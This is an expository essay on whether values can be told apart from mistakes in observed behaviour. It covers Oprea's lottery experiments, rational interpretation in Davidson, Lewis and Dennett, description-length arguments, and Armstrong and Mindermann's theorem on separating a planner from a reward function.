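Limited time and attention could easily explain why someone responds too little to evidence, but it is harder to see why they would make someone respond in the wrong direction. Another commentary on Lieder and Griffiths's article describes two such cases and calls them "anti-Bayesian", because they conflict with Bayes' rule for revising beliefs. Someone who is 90% sure of a claim gives it odds of 9 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true reduces those odds to 9 to 4, or 69%. A person in a hurry might only go down to 80%, but no amount of evidence against the claim should raise their confidence to 95%.

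This seems to have happened in an experiment Batson did in 1975. He gave people who believed that Jesus was the Son of God a fake news report saying that, in newly discovered letters, the writers of the New Testament admitted the Bible was a fraud. Participants who disbelieved the report kept their faith as it was, while those who accepted it came to believe more strongly that Jesus was the Son of God. Psychologists call this belief polarisation. The commentary explains it as a defence of beliefs that are central to someone's identity.

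The other case involves the senses. When two objects weigh the same, the smaller one feels heavier, although most people expect larger things to weigh more. Won and colleagues (2019) produced an extreme version with a stack of three boxes of equal size, one weighing 250 grams and the others 30 grams each. People who lifted the heavy box alone, and then all three together, said the single box felt heavier than the whole stack.

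Lieder and Griffiths answer that an ordinary Bayesian model can produce the illusion with the boxes. They assume that people estimate an object's volume and density separately, shift each estimate towards what is typical, and multiply the two. For example, a typical object might have a volume of 2 boxes and a density of 177 grams per box, halfway between the single box and the stack.

If people move their estimate of volume halfway towards the typical value and their estimate of density a quarter of the way, the single box seems to weigh 1.5 × 232 ≈ 350 grams and the stack 2.5 × 122 ≈ 300 grams, so the illusion appears. But if they move both estimates halfway, the single box seems to weigh 320 grams and the stack 350, so there is no illusion. The explanation therefore depends on how uncertain people are about volume and density and on what they consider typical. Researchers would have to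 measure these separately before the illusion could count as support for the model.

Lieder and Griffiths point to existing models in which belief polarisation is rational, including one by Jern and colleagues. The commentary had already discussed that model, which explains polarisation by letting people infer that unwelcome evidence comes from an unreliable source. This doesn't seem to fit participants who accepted the report. A modeller could add that people get comfort from their faith and protect it when it is under threat. That may well be true, but the modeller would then have one more quantity, comfort, to choose after seeing the result. Lieder and Griffiths do say that people may be far from rational in some situations.

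### Is risk aversion a taste or a mistake?

A recent dispute in economics concerns behaviour that economists have often treated as part of people's preferences. People typically value a 90% chance of $25 at less than its average payout of $22.50, as if they disliked risk. But they value a 10% chance of $25 at more than its average payout of $2.50, as if they liked risk. Both tendencies reverse for losses, and economists call the four tendencies together the fourfold pattern. People also show loss aversion, refusing to bet on a coin toss unless the possible gain is well above the possible loss. Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky proposed in 1979, accounts for both findings by assuming that people distort probabilities and that losses matter more to them than gains.

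In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) tested whether these patterns have anything to do with risk. He described each lottery as 100 boxes of money, with the participant receiving the contents of one box at random. For the lottery above, 90 boxes contained $25 and ten were empty. He then asked the same people to value a "mirror" of each lottery, which had the same boxes but paid the average of all 100. The mirror of this lottery pays $22.50 for certain, so valuing it at anything else can only lose money.

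People made the same kinds of error with the mirrors. The fourfold pattern was 97% as strong as in the lotteries, and loss aversion was 80% as strong. Participants who departed further from the average in one task also tended to do so in the other (correlation 0.62). By Oprea's classification, 82% of participants showed the patterns without any risk, and only 14% showed them in lotteries alone. Changing how participants were asked for valuations had roughly four times as much effect as removing the risk.

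Oprea concludes that the patterns largely reflect the difficulty of working out what a lottery is worth. He calls the resulting valuations mistakes, but allows that they could be the best choices available given the effort of calculation. In that case they would be resource-rational, and the person's underlying preference might simply be for more money.

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity: comment* that many participants were confused about the task. Three quarters answered at least one comprehension question wrongly and may have mistaken the mirrors for lotteries. This group's valuations were also very noisy. These participants violated stochastic dominance 5 to 10 times as often as people in earlier studies, for instance by valuing a smaller chance of a prize above a larger chance of the same prize. Among the remaining quarter,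 the median valuation of the mirrors was correct or nearly correct, but the median valuation of the lotteries still showed the usual patterns. A Data Colada blog post about the critique adds that Oprea's article does not explain how complexity would produce these particular patterns.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the questions were meant to train participants. They received corrections and made fewer errors as they went along, so one wrong answer doesn't show that someone was still confused when the experiment began. He also objects to the use of the median. Even among participants who answered every question correctly, the average valuation of the mirrors shows both patterns, and about 75% of the errors are in the direction prospect theory predicts. The correlation between lotteries and mirrors also remains strong in this group.

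The choice between mean and median matters because careless answers alone could produce the fourfold pattern. Suppose participants choose a value between $0 and $25, and one in ten chooses at random while the rest answer correctly. The random answers would average $12.50, raising the mean valuation of a mirror worth $2.50 by $1 and lowering that of a mirror worth $22.50 by $1. Most of the errors would be in the direction prospect theory predicts, since more of the range lies on that side, but the median would not move. If the same people were careless with both lotteries and mirrors, their errors on the two would also be correlated.

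Carelessness remains a possible explanation after Oprea's reply. His critics haven't ruled out complexity either, because they keep only a quarter of the sample, and among people with just one or two wrong answers, even the median valuation of the mirrors shows the patterns. The careful participants are the most informative, because the typical one could value a mirror correctly and still misvalued the lottery. Difficulty with averaging alone is therefore unlikely to explain their lottery valuations. Those valuations may reflect a genuine taste, or risk may make the problem harder to think about, as Oprea suggests, citing evidence from Martínez-Marquina and colleagues.

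An assistant that manages someone's money should act differently depending on whether the person's choices reflect tastes or mistakes. Suppose the owner of the 90% lottery would sell it for $18. If this is a taste, the assistant should accept $18, giving up $4.50 on average to spare the owner the risk. If it is a mistake about a complicated object, the assistant should explain that the lottery pays $22.50 on average, and keep the lottery if it can't reach the owner. Oprea favours the second approach and argues that policymakers should not treat these patterns as tastes when they judge what is good for people. If Banki and colleagues are right, the mirrors are no reason to ignore the owner's apparent dislike of risk, though they don't prove that it is a value either.

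Even if Oprea is right, some risk aversion would remain. Someone who prefers a certain $400,000 to a coin toss for $1 million may expect the first $400,000 to improve their life more than the next $600,000 would. Ordinary expected utility theory allows for this, and an experiment with $25 prizes provides little evidence about such choices. An assistant that treated all caution as a miscalculation would take risks with people's savings that they have good reason to avoid.

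## How does a rational interpretation differ from the simplest causal explanation?

Oprea and his critics disagree about whether people's lottery valuations reflect tastes or mistakes. The valuations alone cannot settle this, so an observer needs some standard for choosing between explanations. A rational interpretation attributes to the person the beliefs and desires that make their behaviour most reasonable. The simplest causal explanation is the shortest account of the process that produces the behaviour, whether or not that account makes the behaviour reasonable.

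### The bakery window

Suppose someone watches the dieter for 40 evenings. The bakery is open every time, but on 12 evenings the blind hides the cakes from the street. The dieter still buys cake on seven evenings in ten, but these are exactly the 28 evenings when the cakes are visible.

An observer who wanted the simplest causal explanation would probably settle on a habit in which the sight of cakes in the window triggers a purchase. This fits all 40 evenings, but it doesn't give the dieter much of a reason, since the bakery sells the same cakes when the blind is down. A rational interpreter would look for a reason to act differently when the blind is down. Perhaps the dieter likes fresh cake, dislikes stale cake, and believes that the baker lowers the blind when only stale cakes are left. This explanation fits the same 40 evenings and takes longer to state, but it gives the dieter a good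 reason for what they do on every one of them.

An assistant that accepted the rational interpretation would find out when the bakery takes its cakes out of the oven. The habit explanation leaves open whether the dieter wants cake at all, so an assistant that accepted it would need to learn more before helping. An assistant could test the two explanations by telling the dieter that the cakes are equally fresh when the blind is down. If the dieter then starts buying on those evenings too, the belief about freshness was probably real, but if nothing changes, habit looks more likely.

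The simplest causal explanation is often also the rational interpretation. Suppose roadworks close a different street each week, and the dieter always takes whichever detour still leads to the bakery. A list of turns would need a new line for every closure, whereas "the dieter is trying to reach the bakery" covers them all, including future ones. This explanation is the shortest, and it also makes the detours reasonable. We would expect the two to coincide when behaviour adapts to obstacles, and to differ when it follows a cue that has little to do with anything the person plausibly wants.

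### Charity and the intentional stance

Philosophers developed rational interpretation partly to explain how anyone can understand a stranger. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who hears an unknown language. Speakers accept a sentence as true because of what it means and what they believe, and the interpreter knows neither. Davidson's solution was to apply the principle of charity, which assumes that the speakers' beliefs are mostly true by the interpreter's own standards, and then work out the meanings. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning do something similar when they assume a planner and solve for the utility function. Davidson argued that charity is necessary because, if we cannot find largely consistent and true beliefs in a creature's behaviour, we have no reason to count it as having beliefs at all.

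In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis asked how someone who knew all the physical facts about an imaginary man called Karl could work out what Karl believes, wants and means. One of his principles is that the interpreter should attribute beliefs and desires that give Karl good reasons for what he does. Another is that these should be the beliefs and desires Karl ought to have, given the life he has led, which allows for mistakes that anyone with his evidence would make.

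Without the requirement about what Karl ought to want, an interpreter could credit the dieter with a basic desire to buy cake whenever the blind is up. Every purchase would serve this desire perfectly, but it is an odd thing to want for its own sake. Icard describes a related disagreement among philosophers. Some think rationality is coherence between a person's attitudes, while others think it requires responding to the right reasons. Coherence alone leaves too many interpretations of the dieter. To exclude the odd ones, an interpreter has to decide which desires are sensible, which is a normative assumption.

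Daniel Dennett calls his version of rational interpretation the intentional stance. Someone who takes this stance towards something treats it as a rational agent, works out what it should believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. People do this with chess computers as well as with each other. Someone who takes what Dennett calls the physical stance instead predicts what something will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics.

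A common objection is that charitable interpreters invent reasons. Dennett himself gave an extreme example in *True Believers* (1981), where a lectern could be described as a perfectly rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. Nothing the lectern does contradicts this description. The danger is more practical with people, who sometimes act for no good reason. An interpreter who insists on finding one will credit them with desires they don't have. For example, the assistant that looks up baking times may be doing so for someone who just reacts to windows.

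Dennett replies that the story about the lectern is useless, because it doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't predict already. The story about freshness does help, since it lets us predict that the dieter will buy differently after hearing that the hidden cakes are fresh. Davidson had given another reply in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). A person can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. The reason explains the action only if it caused the action.

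A third reply is that we should credit people with the attitudes we would expect someone like us to have in their place, even when these are mistaken. Richard Grandy proposed this in *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973). In his example, Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The only man Paul can see with a martini glass is drinking water and isn't a philosopher. A philosopher in the garden, out of Paul's sight, is drinking the only martini at the party. The most charitable interpretation makes Paul's remark true, but it is much more plausible that he is wrong about the man in front of him.

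These replies rule out the lectern and many other invented reasons, and they also make rational interpretation depend on evidence about causes. An interpreter who accepts Davidson's point has to find out whether a belief about freshness or just the sight of cakes causes the purchases. Both standards then require much the same evidence.

### Description length

An explanation's length, or description length, is the number of bits (binary digits) needed to write it down in some fixed language. A fair comparison also counts the bits needed to record whatever the explanation leaves open. If an explanation gives the observed behaviour a probability P, recording that behaviour takes a further −log₂ P bits. Behaviour that the explanation makes certain adds nothing, and each choice it treats as a fair coin toss adds one bit.

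The lengths in the second column of the following table are invented for the 40 evenings at the bakery, and the third column is calculated with the formula.

| Explanation | Bits to state it | Bits for the remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (list what happened each evening) | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| prefers cake, with random error (buys 70% of the time) | 8 | 35 | 43 |
| buys cake when it is visible in the window | 10 | 0 | 10 |
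| wants fresh cake, and believes the blind hides stale cake | 25 | 0 | 25 |

The explanation based on random error is worse than a plain list because it misses the pattern. The habit is 15 bits shorter than the belief about freshness. A standard way to turn lengths into probabilities is to give an explanation of length ℓ a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. The habit would then be about 33,000 times as probable as the belief.

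That ratio is only as reliable as the assumed lengths, which depend on the language. The difference would be smaller in a language with a single short word for "wants it only if it seems fresh". Changing the language can alter a length by at most the size of a translation program, so a long enough record usually outweighs this effect. But here both explanations fit every evening perfectly, so another thousand evenings of the same kind would leave the gap at 15 bits.

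Short explanations tend to predict well because there are so few of them. Only about two million explanations have 20 bits or fewer. If the dieter had decided by tossing a coin each evening, any one explanation that made definite predictions would have about a one in a trillion chance of matching all 40 evenings. The chance that any of the two million matched would be at most about one in 500,000. So when a short explanation fits a long record, it probably reflects a real regularity. If we allow a little over 40 bits, we can always find an explanation that fits, because we can write out what the dieter did each evening.

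Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use a more general result that goes back to Ray Solomonoff. Imagine predicting someone's behaviour with a weighted average of the predictions of all possible programs, where each program d has weight 2^(−ℓ). The average probability M of any record of behaviour is then at least 2^(−ℓ) times the probability that d gives it. Taking logarithms,

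−log₂ M ≤ −log₂ P(record | d) + ℓ

If one of the programs is right about the person and is 10 bits long, recording the behaviour using the average of the programs' predictions will never take more than 10 extra bits in total, however long the observer watches. The shorter the correct program, the sooner the average predicts almost as well as that program. No real computer can calculate this average over all programs. The result guarantees good predictions, but these may come from several programs that describe quite different causes.

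### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg use this machinery to decide which of Dennett's stances suits a system. They call a system a device if we describe it directly by how it responds to inputs, and an agent if we describe it by what it is trying to achieve. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because a wish to reach the ground would not explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "start heating when the room is too cold" and "keep the room at this temperature" are about equally simple.

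Their method starts with even odds that a system is an agent or a device and updates them by Bayes's rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Here M_g is the average probability of the behaviour across all the agents considered, and M_d is the average across all the devices. An average over many possible rules gives a low probability to any one pattern of behaviour, so it automatically penalises flexible explanations.

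Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle chooses each move based on what is in front of it and which way it last moved, which allows about 10^14 different rules. Described as an agent, it takes the quickest route to one of the four balloons, with occasional random errors. The table shows some of their results converted into bits, where fewer bits means a better explanation.

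| What the triangle does | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| runs in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| goes straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 |
| reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 121 | 104 |
| heads for one balloon, then changes to another | 93 | 44 |
| moves at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

Listing the moves takes two bits per step. For the circling triangle that comes to 50 bits, which is fewer than describing it as an agent takes. The random triangle's moves have no pattern, so neither explanation is shorter than the 200-bit list. The triangle that took nearly twice as long as necessary to reach the blue balloon still counted as an agent, because the balloon was difficult to reach and a simple reactive rule would rarely get there.

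The example of the triangle that switched goals is the most relevant to human values. The 44 bits come from a model that allows agents to switch goals. When Orseau and colleagues used agents with a single fixed goal, the figure rose to 133 bits, and the device became a much better explanation. So a system can look mindless because the observer has too narrow an idea of how agents behave. Someone who gives in to temptation might look like a device to an observer who models human error only as random noise.

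Orseau and colleagues treat goals as one way of shortening a description of behaviour. Their method looks for the simplest description, with rational interpretations among the candidates, rather than for the goal that would make the triangle's movements most reasonable. This is a good safeguard against invented reasons, but the system may not internally represent the goal that the method selects. They mention the part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks a move without searching ahead. It only reacts to the board, yet "it wants to win at Go" is a far shorter description than a list of its numerical settings.

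The distinction between agents and devices is also less sharp when the devices include every possible program. One such program computes what an agent with a given goal would do, so redescribing any agent as a device takes a fixed number of extra bits. The next section covers Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which concerns a similar difficulty in separating a planner from a utility function.

### How people judge explanations

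In *A computational framework for understanding the roles of simplicity and rational support*, Jern, Derrow-Pinion and Piergiovanni tested which qualities people look for when they explain someone else's behaviour. They define the rational support of an explanation as the probability that a person with the beliefs and desires it includes would make the observed choice. Being late for a meeting rationally supports a driver's decision to speed, but knowing who the first president of the United States was does not. Simplicity depends on how many factors the explanation includes and how they are connected.

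In the first experiment, 105 people read about Lori, who arrives at a meeting where Alice, Bob and Carol are already sitting in a row. Participants saw where Lori sat and rated 13 explanations, such as "Lori wanted to sit near Alice", from 1 to 7. A replication had 85 participants. In the second experiment, 45 people wrote their own explanations, and 39 of them gave one of the same 13. The third experiment tested explanations based on beliefs. A hundred people read that someone who liked or disliked clowns had chosen a seat at a show with three stages, and they rated explanations about where that person believed the clown would perform.

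The table shows how closely four models matched the average ratings, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

| Model | Lori's desires | Replication | Beliefs (likes clowns) | Beliefs (dislikes clowns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| simplicity alone | 0.00 | −0.06 | −0.02 | 0.07 |
| rational support alone | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| both, combined by Bayes's rule | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
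| both, multiplied without Bayes's rule | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

Rational support clearly matters in every experiment. Simplicity is useless alone, since "near Alice" and "far from Alice" are equally simple but only one explains where Lori sat. For explanations about desires, simplicity improved the predictions when Jern and colleagues multiplied it by how well the seat suited Lori's wishes. This measure of fit ignored whether other seats would have suited her wishes nearly as well. When Lori sat nearest Alice, participants rated "near Alice" 1 point higher than "near Alice, but far from Bob and Carol", though both explain the seat. The difference was 0.64 points in the replication, and a statistical test better suited to rating scales did not confirm it in either experiment.

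For explanations about beliefs, adding simplicity made the predictions worse. Jern and colleagues suggest that someone who reads "he believed the clown would be on stage A" infers that he did not also believe, for example, that the magician would be on stage B, because the explanation would otherwise have included that belief. Readers would then take the short explanations to cover all three stages and to be as complex as the long ones.

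These results suggest that people lean towards rational interpretation, but every explanation on the list was about what someone wanted or believed. None was about a habit, such as "Lori always takes the third chair", so the experiments only compare longer reasons with shorter ones. Participants also judged how satisfying the explanations were, which may differ from how likely they are to be true.

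### Predicting choices without finding values

An observer who only wanted to predict behaviour could ignore both standards and train a neural network on as many choices as possible. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) tried this with choices between gambles in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) describes the dataset, which contains 242,879 judgments, collected online, on 13,006 pairs of gambles. Peterson and colleagues used 9,831 pairs, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset.

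The first networks had to follow a classical theory. In expected utility theory, the value of a gamble is Σ p·u(x), where p is the probability of each payoff x. The network could learn any utility function u, and the best one predicted the more popular gamble in 81.4% of pairs. In prospect theory, people also distort the probabilities by a function w, so the value is Σ w(p)·u(x). With the best w and u, accuracy rose to 82.3%. A network that could combine all the information about both gambles in any way reached 84.8%.

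The unconstrained network needed a lot of data to do this. Ho and Griffiths report that in a 2015 competition with only 90 pairs to learn from, theories from psychology and economics generally beat standard machine learning.

The two classical theories differed in fit by less than one percentage point, but the choice between them matters a great deal for inferring values. Under expected utility theory, someone who turns down a risky investment can only do so because of how much they want the possible payoffs. Under prospect theory, they may also overweight a small chance of loss. A slightly better fit is weak evidence about which theory describes a particular person, and it cannot show that a distorted probability is a mistake.

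With the unconstrained network, it is not even clear where to look for values, because it calculates the chance of choosing gamble A from A and B together and doesn't assign A a value of its own. Peterson and colleagues found that this was the main reason for its success, since how people treat a gamble depends on the alternative. People may really care about what they are giving up, or the comparison may mislead them, but the network predicts the choice equally well in either case.

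Peterson and colleagues then built a more readable model that was nearly as accurate, at 84.2%, and needed less data. It has two utility functions and two ways of weighting probabilities, and it mixes them in proportions that depend on the pair of gambles. One of the utility functions shows strong loss aversion. The mixture is enough to predict a choice, but to help the person we would have to know whether one of the two functions represents what they want, and the data on choices do not show this.

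*Over precise predictions cannot identify good choice models (2022)* gives another reason for caution about predictive accuracy. Fudenberg and colleagues had estimated, from people's valuations of gambles, that a model using the same information as a later version of prospect theory could reduce that theory's error by at most about 5%. The reported reductions for the best predictive models are nearly 50%. Both figures could be right, because valuing a gamble and choosing between two are different tasks, but the gap makes it harder to treat accuracy as a sign that a model correctly explains people's choices.

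Researchers have since trained language models on a much wider range of behaviour. Binz and colleagues (2025) trained Centaur, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 10.7 million choices from 160 psychological experiments. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on the same data. With suitable training settings, a 0.6-billion-parameter model predicted new participants' choices in those experiments as well as Centaur did. In 18 experiments not used in training, the larger models were clearly better, and only three of the fourteen beat the best model not trained on human choices.

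Oh and Gobet tested whether such models only continue the pattern of a participant's earlier choices, as critics had suspected. They kept those choices but replaced the details of what participants saw and were told with vague phrases like "a shape" or "some points". Averaged over 27 experiments, the predictions became worse than chance, so the models do use those details. But Oh and Gobet say that accurate prediction does not explain the process behind a choice.

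They propose using the models to estimate how much of people's behaviour anyone could predict, at least in familiar experiments. If a resource-rational model falls well short of that level, it has missed something systematic. Ho and Griffiths describe how Agrawal and colleagues used a neural network in a similar way to study over 10 million judgments about which pedestrians a self-driving car should hit when it cannot avoid a collision. Agrawal and colleagues used the network's predictions to find features that a more readable model had left out. If one of those features were how wealthy a pedestrian looked, including it would improve the predictions, but the car's designers would still have to decide whether it was a value to respect or a prejudice to ignore.

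## Can simplicity or rationality tell values apart from mistakes?

Suppose a neural network learned to predict the dieter perfectly. We would then know the dieter's whole policy at the bakery, which is to buy cake when it is visible in the window and walk past when the blind is down, but we still wouldn't know whether the dieter wants cake. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that nobody can find this out from behaviour alone, and argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't help.

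### Any values fit any behaviour

In their set-up, the observer already knows the person's policy, including what the person would do in situations that never come up, so watching for longer would provide no new information. The observer tries to split the policy π into a planner p and a reward function R, with p(R) = π. The theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy.

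In the proof, a planner is any rule that assigns a policy to each reward function. For any policy π and any reward function R, let p be the planner that assigns π to every reward function. Then p(R) = π.

For example, let R give 1 for walking past the bakery and −1 for buying cake, whether the blind is up or down. The planner "buy cake when it is visible, whatever you want" turns this R into the dieter's actual behaviour. It would produce the same behaviour if R gave 1 for buying cake. This is an absurd account of someone's mind, but it never makes a wrong prediction, so no observation can count against it.

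Armstrong and Mindermann add that for any policy a planner can produce, some reward function makes the planner produce it. An observer who assumes the wrong planner can therefore still find values that fit the behaviour perfectly, and cannot tell from the fit that the planner is wrong.

Researchers already knew of two milder ambiguities. First, doubling all of a person's utilities, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change their preferences, so an observer needn't choose between the versions. Second, behaviour in one environment can fit several goals, such as when the same street leads to the bakery and the bus stop. Watching the person in enough different environments resolves this second ambiguity if they always choose optimally. It doesn't resolve the ambiguity in the theorem, because the absurd planner can have an entry for every environment.

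An assistant that knows nothing about R can't guarantee small losses either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure these losses by regret, the difference between the best result available under R and the result the assistant gets. They cite a proof by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function gives it at least half the largest possible regret. Suppose the assistant must either bring cake or not, and each option is worth between −1 and 1. The largest possible regret is 2, which occurs when the assistant picks an option worth −1 and the other is worth 1. Tossing a coin limits the expected regret to 1, and no other method can guarantee less.

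### Three short explanations of the dieter

The usual way to deal with too many explanations is to prefer the short ones. Armstrong and Mindermann reply with three pairs of planner and reward function that are short and fit any policy, but tell an assistant nothing useful. Two of them use a reward function built from the policy itself:

R_π(s, a) = 1 if π(s) = a, and 0 otherwise

Here s is the situation and a is the action, so R_π rewards the person for doing whatever they actually do. A greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and an anti-greedy planner takes the one with the lowest.

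| Pair | What the dieter wants | How the dieter decides | What a helpful assistant would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| indifferent planner, zero reward | nothing, since every action is worth 0 | follows the policy regardless of reward | anything at all |
| greedy planner, R_π | to buy cake when it is visible and walk past when it isn't (1 each time) | takes the action worth most | help the dieter carry on as before |
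| anti-greedy planner, −R_π | to avoid doing exactly those things (−1 each time) | takes the action worth least | stop the dieter from buying visible cake, and get them to buy it when the blind is down |

All three pairs match the 40 evenings of the previous section and would match another thousand.

To see why they are short, let K stand for the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. Given a program for the policy, a few extra instructions produce any of the three pairs. The indifferent planner needs "ignore the reward", and R_π needs "give 1 if the action matches the policy, otherwise 0". Picking the highest reward takes a short loop, and the anti-greedy pair adds two minus signs. So for some small number c,

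K(each of the three pairs) ≤ K(π) + c

In the other direction, anyone who has a pair that fits can get the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. This also takes only a few instructions, so

K(π) ≤ K(any pair that fits) + c

Together, these mean that no pair that fits is more than 2c bits shorter than any of the three. In the previous section's table, the habit took 10 bits and the belief about stale cake took 25. If the extra instructions take 3 bits, each of the three pairs takes 13 bits, and a preference for short descriptions gives each about 4,000 times as much weight as the explanation about stale cake.

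The size of c depends on the language. Someone could invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for the correct planner and reward function, while every other pair takes pages to write. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the few basic instructions above have short programs, as they do in ordinary programming languages. This requirement seems fair, since anyone designing a language to favour the correct pair would already have to know which pair was correct.

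Minus signs are also a problem for sensible explanations. Suppose the dieter would be better off without cake, so that buying it is worth −0.3 and walking past is worth 0. The dieter picks whichever option seems better, but seeing the cake adds 0.5 to the apparent value of buying it. The dieter therefore buys the cake when it is in view, because buying seems to be worth 0.2, and walks past when the blind is down.

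The same behaviour results if the reward is reversed, so that buying cake is worth 0.3, and the planner changes the sign of every reward before doing the same calculation. This describes someone who would be better off with cake, tries to deprive themselves of it, and fails whenever they see some. The description is two minus signs longer than the original. Reversing both signs in any pair of planner and reward gives another pair that produces the same behaviour and is about as simple, so preferring simpler pairs hardly helps to distinguish what someone wants from what they want to avoid.

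Other measures of simplicity don't help much. A penalty on running time would count against explanations that use R_π, because calculating it for every action means running the policy once for each, but the indifferent planner runs the policy only once. Limiting the length of the planner alone permits the greedy pair, and limiting the length of the reward function alone permits the zero reward. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann answer that one could then combine the pairs, for instance by treating the dieter as indifferent when the cakes are visible and greedy when the blind is down.

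### Is the sensible explanation really longer?

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the three pairs are close to the shortest possible length. They only conjecture that a reasonable pair, meaning one that fits human judgements about rationality, is much longer. They support the conjecture with research on anchoring. In an experiment by Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods. A planner that includes this bias has to specify how strong the effect is for each person and product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also point out that after thousands of years of work on human rationality, nobody has found a simple procedure for getting from behaviour to values.

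Armstrong has since put the argument in terms of information. A person's preferences and biases together contain more information than their policy, because many combinations of the two produce the same policy. In the greedy pair, no action is a mistake, so the pair contains no other information about biases. He compares the sensible pair to a compressed file that unpacks into two pictures, and a degenerate pair to a file that unpacks into only the first. If the second picture is detailed and can't be worked out from the first, the file containing both must be larger.

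One objection is that an explanation can contain more information about a person and still be the shortest way to generate their behaviour. A few desires and biases might be enough to produce a long and complicated life. The shortest program for the policy would then already contain the sensible pair, and the three degenerate pairs would be slightly longer because they add instructions to that program. Armstrong accepts that this is possible in principle, but he counts the failure to find any such simple derivation as evidence against it.

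The objection is a good one against the conjecture, but it would not make simplicity a reliable guide to values. Suppose the sensible pair is the shortest, and the three degenerate pairs and the sensible pair's negation are each 3 bits longer. Each of these four then has an eighth of the sensible pair's weight. Even if we ignore every other explanation, the probability of the sensible pair is 1/(1 + 4/8), or two thirds. Observing more behaviour would never change this probability, because all five pairs make the same predictions.

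We could use the same trick in physics by describing the universe as starting out empty, with a single law that lists everything that will ever happen. Physicists haven't abandoned simplicity because of this, so perhaps we shouldn't abandon it for values either. Armstrong replies that physicists mainly want to know what happens, and they could learn that from a complete list. But an assistant that knows everything a person will do still has to decide which of those things to help with. The comparison is closer when physicists ask what would have happened under different conditions, because they can't learn that from a bare list of events. Even then, they have no rival theory that makes all the same predictions but reverses every recommendation.

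### What a demand for rationality adds

If simplicity isn't enough, we might also require the person to be reasonably rational, as Davidson and Lewis did. Armstrong and Mindermann don't check their pairs against this requirement, so the following analysis is not theirs, though it starts from the regret they calculate for each pair.

The requirement could mean that people mostly get what they want. That would exclude the anti-greedy pair, under which the dieter gets −1 every evening when 0 was available, the worst possible record. But the indifferent pair still meets the requirement, because a dieter who wants nothing has zero regret whatever happens.

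A stricter requirement is that people would also succeed if they wanted something else. This excludes the indifferent planner, because a dieter with that planner would keep buying cake even if they came to hate it. It also excludes the person who wants cake but tries to deprive themselves of it. The stricter requirement is necessary here because, if we judged by success alone, we would choose this perverse explanation over the ordinary one. The person who wants cake gets it on 28 evenings out of 40, whereas the dieter who gives in to temptation gets what they want on only 12.

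The greedy pair passes both tests. A greedy planner can be short-sighted, but R_π depends only on the present action, so there is nothing to plan ahead for. Under this pair, the dieter wants to buy cake when the blind is up, wants to walk past when it is down, and always does what they want. No explanation that includes a mistake can make the dieter look more rational. So if we apply rational interpretation without limiting what people may want, we conclude that they wanted to do everything they did.

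Adding random error leads to the same problem. Rawat and Rust note that a trivial reward function, the logarithm of the probability of each choice, fits any behaviour perfectly. For a dieter who buys cake 70% of the time, cake gets log(0.7) ≈ −0.36 and no cake gets log(0.3) ≈ −1.20. The difference is about 0.85, the same as the Boltzmann formula gave for the dieter earlier. The calculation works for any percentages, so the fit is no evidence that the dieter likes cake.

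We could limit the wants that we attribute to people. Suppose the blind makes no difference to what the dieter wants, because the cakes are equally good either way. R then gives the same value to buying cake every evening, and the same value to walking past. Unless these two values are exactly equal, the dieter must be making mistakes, either on the 28 evenings when they buy or on the 12 when they don't. The demand for success favours the smaller number of mistakes, so we would conclude that the dieter wants cake and forgets about it when it is out of sight. That is wrong if the dieter is really giving in to temptation. Limiting wants in this way can show that someone is making mistakes, but we need a further assumption to tell which of their choices are the mistakes.

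### Does hesitation count against the greedy pair?

Someone who simply wants to do whatever they do has nothing to think about before acting. If the dieter often stands at the window for half a minute before going in, the pause looks like evidence that they are weighing one thing against another.

Suppose a person described by the greedy pair would pause on 5% of evenings, perhaps because of a phone call, and a person with mixed feelings on half of them. Each pause multiplies the odds in favour of mixed feelings by 10, and each evening without one multiplies them by 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. Five pauses in ten evenings therefore multiply the odds by about 4,000.

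But this calculation assumes that the dieter doesn't want to pause. In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, the situation s can include everything that has happened so far, so we can treat "stand at the window for another second" as one more action, and R_π gives it 1 whenever the dieter does it. In this version, the dieter wanted to stand there for half a minute and then wanted to buy cake. Any hesitation we can observe is part of the policy, so the greedy pair fits it perfectly.

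To count hesitation as evidence, we have to assume that thinking is a burden people accept only to make a better decision. Resource-rational models make this assumption, which is plausible for a dieter outside a bakery but less so for someone who enjoys chess problems or window-shopping. Because it is partly an assumption about what people value, observation alone can't establish it.

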